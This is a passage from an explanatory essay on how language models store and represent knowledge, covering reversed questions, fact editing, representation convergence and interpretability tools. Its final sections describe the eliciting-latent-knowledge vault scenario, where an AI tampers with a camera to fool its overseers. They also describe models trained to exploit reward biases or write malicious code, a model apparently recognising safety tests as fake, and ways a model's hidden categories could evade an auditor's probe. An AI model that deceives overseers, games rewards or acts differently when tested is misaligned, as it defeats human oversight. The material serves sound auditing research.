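More recent models have much less trouble with reversed questions about well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models, and all but one recalled less when the question was reversed. GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reversed ones. The smaller gap doesn't show that newer models infer a fact's reverse from the order they learned, because these questions differ from those Berglund and colleagues used, and a larger training set may contain more facts in both orders.

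The same study, Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, also gave the models multiple-choice questions. In this format, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, and were easier for nine. The study concludes that the reversal curse is a failure to recall an association that the model has encoded. It also found recall failures more generally: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. When the models can reason first, they miss only 11 to 12 per cent.

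Correct multiple-choice answers about reversed facts don't show that a model stores those facts in both directions. Asked which of four actors is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can recall each actor's mother and check for a match. A model that reasons before answering can do the same with candidates it generates. We would expect both results from a model that stored facts in only one direction but had enough time to search them.

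The objection also depends on a narrow idea of format. In the Tom and Mary example, the weights contained the pairing in both directions, but the network could use it in only one. Davis and colleagues argued that a format includes the inferences it makes easy. If so, a fact that a model can retrieve in only one direction is in a different format from one it can retrieve in both, even if the information is the same. But the objection does rule out the stronger conclusion that a model which fails a reversed question has no information about the answer.

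### Changing one fact

In the net of "next month" links, one misdirected link spoils many answers, whereas a mistake in the lookup table spoils only one. Researchers can test language models in a similar way by editing a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method that changes an MLP's weights so that the key for a fact returns a new value. In its simplest form, the new table of weights is

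W′ = W + (v_new − Wk)kᵀ/(k · k)

Multiplying the edited matrix W′ by k gives exactly v_new, while multiplying it by any vector at right angles to k gives the same result as before the edit. The edit is designed to change nothing else, but a change in one fact often changes others. If a country has a new prime minister, for example, the prime minister's spouse is also someone new.

Groups led by Zexuan Zhong and Roi Cohen tested such consequences in 2023. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact, but often failed on questions that depended on it. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights. A model would behave this way if its weights held separate entries, like the rows of the calendar table.

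Edits are weaker evidence than the reversal experiments, though, because they bypass the way the model normally learns. A model trained on thousands of sentences that state a fact may have stored it in several places, and changing one copy would leave the old answer in the others. The old answer might then persist because the model has redundant copies, or because the edit was crude, rather than because each fact is isolated.

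### Combining two facts

To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" by reasoning, a model has to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could also answer correctly without finding the year if its training texts mentioned her together with the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

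*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removed this shortcut by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned before the fine-tuning. Whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights therefore depends partly on how and when it learned them.

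The order of the layers is one possible reason a model might fail to combine two facts, even if it stores both well. A running vector passes through each layer once before the model produces its next token. Suppose a model retrieves 1984 in layer 20, but the layer that connects 1984 to the United States is layer 10. The vector has already passed layer 10, so the model can't use the year there. If the model writes "1984" first, the year becomes part of the text and passes through all the layers, including layer 10.

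Storage can't be the only difficulty, because models can also fail when all the facts are in the prompt. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which John is the father of Paul, Paul is the father of Ben, and two other families have the same structure. When asked for John's grandson, a model gave the three grandsons nearly equal probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a similar problem. The problem gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The largest transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These are small research models, so the result doesn't carry over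 to the strongest current systems.

More computation can help a model recall even a single fact. In an example from *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash said that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after a reasoning text that contained no useful information. It also answered correctly when the researchers replaced this text with filler of similar length, but not when the filler was very short. The filler can't have supplied the fact, though one question is weak evidence, especially when the wrong answer is only a year off.

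### When memory has a shape

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that networks can also store separate facts in a way that makes distant connections easy to find. They used a graph with many branches that start from one central node and never meet again. They trained a transformer to memorise every link and, for 75 per cent of the branches, to predict the first node from the last. They then tested it on the remaining branches.

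If the network relied on associative memory, it would have to follow up to ten links back, one at a time, without having been shown the intermediate steps for this task. Learning to chain that many lookups should be extremely hard. Yet in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers predicted the correct first node for unseen branches with accuracy as high as 100 per cent.

They could do this because training had moved the vectors for nodes on the same branch close together. The network can find the first node of a branch in a single comparison, by choosing the first node whose vector best matches the last node's, instead of following the whole chain of links. This arrangement, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, also appeared when they trained a network only on individual links. It builds in a default inference that nodes with similar vectors belong together, which they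 warn could also produce false associations. Editing one fact might disturb others for the same reason.

A lack of room for a lookup table doesn't explain the geometry, because small networks could still memorise all the links when the researchers fixed the vectors at their random starting values. In small graphs, a lookup table formed after about two steps of training and the geometry only after about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to the same kind of leading eigenvectors that put the months in a circle, but they can't yet fully explain why deep networks end up with the geometry instead of a lookup table.

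Their evidence comes from artificial graphs, and they describe results on reasoning of this kind in natural language as mixed. Even on the graphs, the network was still subject to the reversal curse. The geometric score for two nodes is a dot product, which is the same in both directions, but for the large graphs the researchers found it important to train the network on every link forwards and backwards.

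## Do networks organise the world as other networks and people do?

GPT-2, Mistral and Llama all place the months on a circle, but they share a design and learned from similar text. Researchers test whether such agreement reflects the world by comparing networks that have less in common, such as one trained on pictures and one trained on text. They also compare a network's categories with people's.

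### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know objects only by their shadows on the wall. On this view, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same scene, so networks that learn enough from either images or text should end up with the same model of the world.

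Huh and colleagues expect networks' representations to converge, mainly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also think that large networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions.

They prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the vectors for observations a and b satisfy

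f(a) · f(b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))) + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. If umbrellas and puddles occur together three times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 1.1. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for words, so both networks learn the same dot products. This extends to other kinds of data the idea that co-occurrence in text puts the months on a circle.

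Real data don't fit the assumption that each description has one matching picture. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. The idea works better for colours. The researchers derived one arrangement of colours from which ones appear near each other in images, and others from language models. All of these arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

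### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by giving both the same items. For each item, they list the k other items with the most similar vectors in each network. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items.

Suppose one network places the months on a circle, another places them on a straight line from January to December, and k is 2. For each month from February to November, the nearest neighbours in both networks are the months just before and after it, so these ten months score 1. January's nearest neighbours are December and February on the circle but February and March on the line, so January scores 0.5, as does December. The average is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 2/11, or about 0.18, for random lists.

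Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the dot products of all pairs after subtracting each network's average vector. It is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of size. For the circle and the line it is only 0.44, even though nearly all the neighbours are the same, because December and January are adjacent on the circle but at opposite ends of the line.

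To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They found each item's nearest neighbours (k = 10) among the images using the vision model, and among the captions using the language model. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But the scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

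### Shuffled captions and larger collections

Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the world, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With a fixed number of test items, CKA rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors, even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two 40-layer models have 1,600 such pairs, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

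Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputing the best score each time, to find what unrelated data would give. After they corrected for this, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, as with the circle and the line.

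In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours match closely. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent, and the nearest item to a car may be any other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images and still compared ten neighbours, the score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a car, a vision model may find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make.

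When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed steady, so the models do agree about broad categories. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the remaining gap, because agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models also share some fine structure. When Koepke and colleagues ranked the distances between images within a single category, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between pairs of vision models.

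These studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use tests of different strength. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order the tests by which imply which, and a pair of models can pass a weak test but fail a stronger one. They also argue that the correction for the number of layers may overcorrect. In one family of models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best pair, the trend kept its direction. Whether networks are converging on the same overall shape is therefore still open.

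The choice of captions matters too. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the trend depends on the data. Scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with agreement at 0.66 when the captions were detailed and written by people, and at 0.46 when they were Wikipedia's short, noisy ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after the detailed captions were shortened to a tenth of their length, so length isn't the main reason for the difference. With good captions, agreement between vision and language models was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their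 result supports agreement on broad categories and doesn't answer the objection about larger collections.

Some of the agreement between networks doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the CKA similarity between language models with random weights was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. CKA's bias towards long vectors may have raised both figures, but it doesn't easily explain why training lowered the score.

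High scores also leave the disjunction problem unsolved, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out. A vision model and a language model that both group huskies with wolves would get the same score whether they represent the animals or one responds to snow in the photographs and the other to the word "snow" in the captions. People also choose what to photograph and write about, so agreement between pictures and text may partly reflect their interests.

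### When equal predictions fix the representation

Mathematicians can say more about two language models that make exactly the same predictions. Leaving out a rescaling step, a language model gives token y after text x the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where f(x) is the final activation vector, g(y) is the stored vector for the token, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The predictions don't determine the vectors completely. If one doubles the first entry of every f(x) and halves the first entry of every g(y), all the dot products stay the same.

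Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, build on earlier proofs that changes of this kind are the only ones possible under a "diversity condition". The final vectors for different texts have to span all the dimensions, and so do the differences between token vectors. If two models with equally long vectors meet this condition and always give the same probabilities, then

f′(x) = A f(x)

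for some fixed, reversible table of weights A.

The condition fails, for example, if the vectors have three entries but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third entry of f(x) then has no effect on the probabilities, so two models can have any values there. Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases and to models whose vectors have different lengths. The linear map then connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions.

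Under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every other model that makes the same predictions. For example, if a linear probe can predict from one model's final vectors whether that model would answer "yes" when asked if a text is in English, some linear probe can do the same for each of the other models.

Angles and distances have no such guarantee. Suppose A stretches the circle of months to three times its width along the line from June to December. On the resulting ellipse, January's two nearest neighbours are December and November instead of December and February. Two models that differed in this way would make identical predictions, but their score for shared neighbours would be only 0.83.

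The theorem covers only the final vectors, so two models could reach them by different steps. It also requires exactly equal predictions, and nearly equal predictions constrain the vectors much less. Suppose the token vectors differ by at most 0.001 in their third entry, and the third entry of f(x) lies between 0 and 10. That entry can then change the difference between two tokens' scores by at most 0.01, and their relative probability by at most about 1 per cent. If one model used the third entry of f(x) for the calendar order of the months and another used it for their alphabetical order, their predictions could be almost the same, even though no linear map could turn one order into the other.

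### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) examines small networks that produce the same picture. Each network draws a single image by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked from sets of random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce Picbreeder's pictures of a skull, an apple and a butterfly.

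Inside the Picbreeder networks, neurons often correspond to recognisable features of the picture, and changing a weight tends to change the picture in a meaningful way. The networks trained by gradient descent are disorganised inside, and changing their weights distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation "unified factored" and the second "fractured entangled". For example, if a network computes one wing of a butterfly and mirrors it, a single change can widen both wings. A fractured network might compute each wing separately, so the same change would widen only one. If the network is also entangled, the change might alter the background as well.

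The contrast could be an illusion if gradient descent had found the same features but spread each one over many neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined principal components as well as single neurons. The trained skull network then looked slightly less fractured, but still far less orderly than the one from Picbreeder. They also changed groups of weights together along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the difference remained.

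*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the difference to how the networks were made. People on Picbreeder kept networks whose variations were interesting, which favours networks that change in meaningful ways, whereas gradient descent optimises only for a close match to the target picture.

This is clear evidence that the same output can come from very different internal structure, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in networks that have to do many things well, and a network that draws one skull has a single task. The order in the orderly networks also came from human choices, so it isn't evidence that the world would produce the same order by itself.

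### Discovered or imposed?

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) applies a long-running debate in the philosophy of science to neural networks. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. A realist about networks would say that training uncovers the factors that generated the data. An idealist would say that architecture, data and training together construct useful features.

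Culcu looked for these positions in five influential papers and classed three as idealist and none as realist. The other two fell under views about whether the parts of a structure exist apart from it. "Eliminative" structuralists say that only the structure exists, while "non-eliminative" structuralists say that the parts exist too, but that each is defined by its position in the structure.

The count is weak evidence about the field. Culcu classified the papers alone and chose them partly because they were accessible to a single researcher. One passage that Culcu uses to class Zachary Lipton's paper as idealist is about what people want from interpretations, not where a network's structure comes from. Huh and colleagues' paper, which is not among the five, is openly realist.

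Culcu's distinction implies that different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns. Vision and language models converge on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions. Even full convergence wouldn't prove that they discover real patterns, since networks can also agree because they share a design or learn from the same people. The months fit neither position neatly. Networks discover the regularities in text about the months rather than inventing them, but people invented the months themselves, and a network trained only on weather data would have no basis for dividing the year into twelve.

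### A reader trained on human answers

The fifth role that Davis and colleagues gave a representation was as the language in which people tell a machine about the world. A network's activation vectors don't have to play that role, so somebody has to translate them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain how a translation could seem to work and still be wrong.

In a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans would tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict that video, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the predictor's internal states.

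Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. A good reporter, which they call the direct translator, would find the diamond among the points and convert its position into one of the person's values. Another reporter, the human simulator, would work out what a person would believe after watching the video and answer with that.

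| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases they understand, such as the first two, and in those cases the reporters give the same answers. The training data therefore provide no reason to prefer the direct translator. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

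*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. It relates this to ontology identification, the problem of finding what in the AI's model corresponds to the things people talk about.

The vault is a hypothetical worst case, and it doesn't show that any existing probe is a human simulator. But a probe trained on human labels is a small reporter, so the same ambiguity applies to it. A linear probe can't simulate a person by itself, but it could find a direction for "what people would say about this", which a model trained on human writing may well have. Allowing more flexible translations doesn't solve the problem, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match a network to almost any account of what it computes.

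### Words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method of translation that doesn't need human labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe activation vectors by the words they make a model more likely to produce. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

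The fraction measures how a small change in the running vector at layer ℓ changes the final vector, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get J_ℓ. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, applies J_ℓ to an activation vector and compares the result with the stored vector for each token to produce a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. On other prompts, the lists identified a bug in some code and the biological function of a protein from its sequence.

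Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that the model can put into words, then tested whether these have other properties. They report that the model can activate such a representation when instructed, use it in reasoning without writing it out, and apply it to different tasks, and that these representations make up only a small part of the model's activity. In one kind of intervention, they swapped a vector's amounts along two word directions and left everything else unchanged. When they suppressed the word directions as a whole, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but was worse at complex internal reasoning, which is evidence that it uses these representations.

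They compare their findings with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialised processes. In a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), two of the theory's developers discuss the separate question of whether the comparison has any bearing on consciousness.

The lens has structural assumptions too. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes a vector as a sum of a few directions with no negative strengths, but its dictionary has one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary. In its basic form, it therefore misses any concept that takes several tokens to express. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same vector has many possible descriptions, and the researchers have to choose how many tokens to allow in each. In roughly the first third of the layers, the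 lists of tokens it produces are mostly unreadable.

Averaging over contexts can also hide a concept. Suppose a language model tracked a board game in terms of "mine" and "yours", as Othello-GPT does. Pushing its representation towards "mine" would make the word "black" more likely on Black's turns and less likely on White's, and the two effects would cancel in the average. The lens might still list the word "mine", but only if the model was disposed to output that word.

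### What a mismatch would mean for an audit

The lens has been useful for checking models. The lists contained "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" for another that was disposed to write malicious code. During some safety evaluations, they contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before.

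In all of these cases, the model's category has an English name. A model might instead group situations by a mixture of file names, formatting and phrasing that happened to occur together in training, and behave badly only in those situations. The lens might then list a few unrelated words, or none that would alarm an auditor. The absence of "trick" from a list is reassuring only if the auditor has reason to think the word would appear if the model were planning to deceive.

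Auditors also can't assume that a check made on one model will work on another. Even if two models make identical predictions and meet the diversity condition, a probe fitted to one may need refitting for the other. If they only behave alike, they may have no matching variable, as with the two kinds of network that draw the same butterfly. The agreement between vision and language models suggests that broad categories carry over better than fine distinctions, but an audit may depend on a fine distinction, such as the one between a diamond and a good fake.

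One partial safeguard is to measure how much of a model's behaviour the named categories account for. When a model still writes fluently after every word direction is removed, an auditor who reads only those directions is missing whatever produces the fluent writing. A second is to stage cases like the third row of the table, where the testers know that the camera image is false, and see which answer the reader gives. But testers can only stage tampering they understand, and Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about plans too complicated for people to follow.
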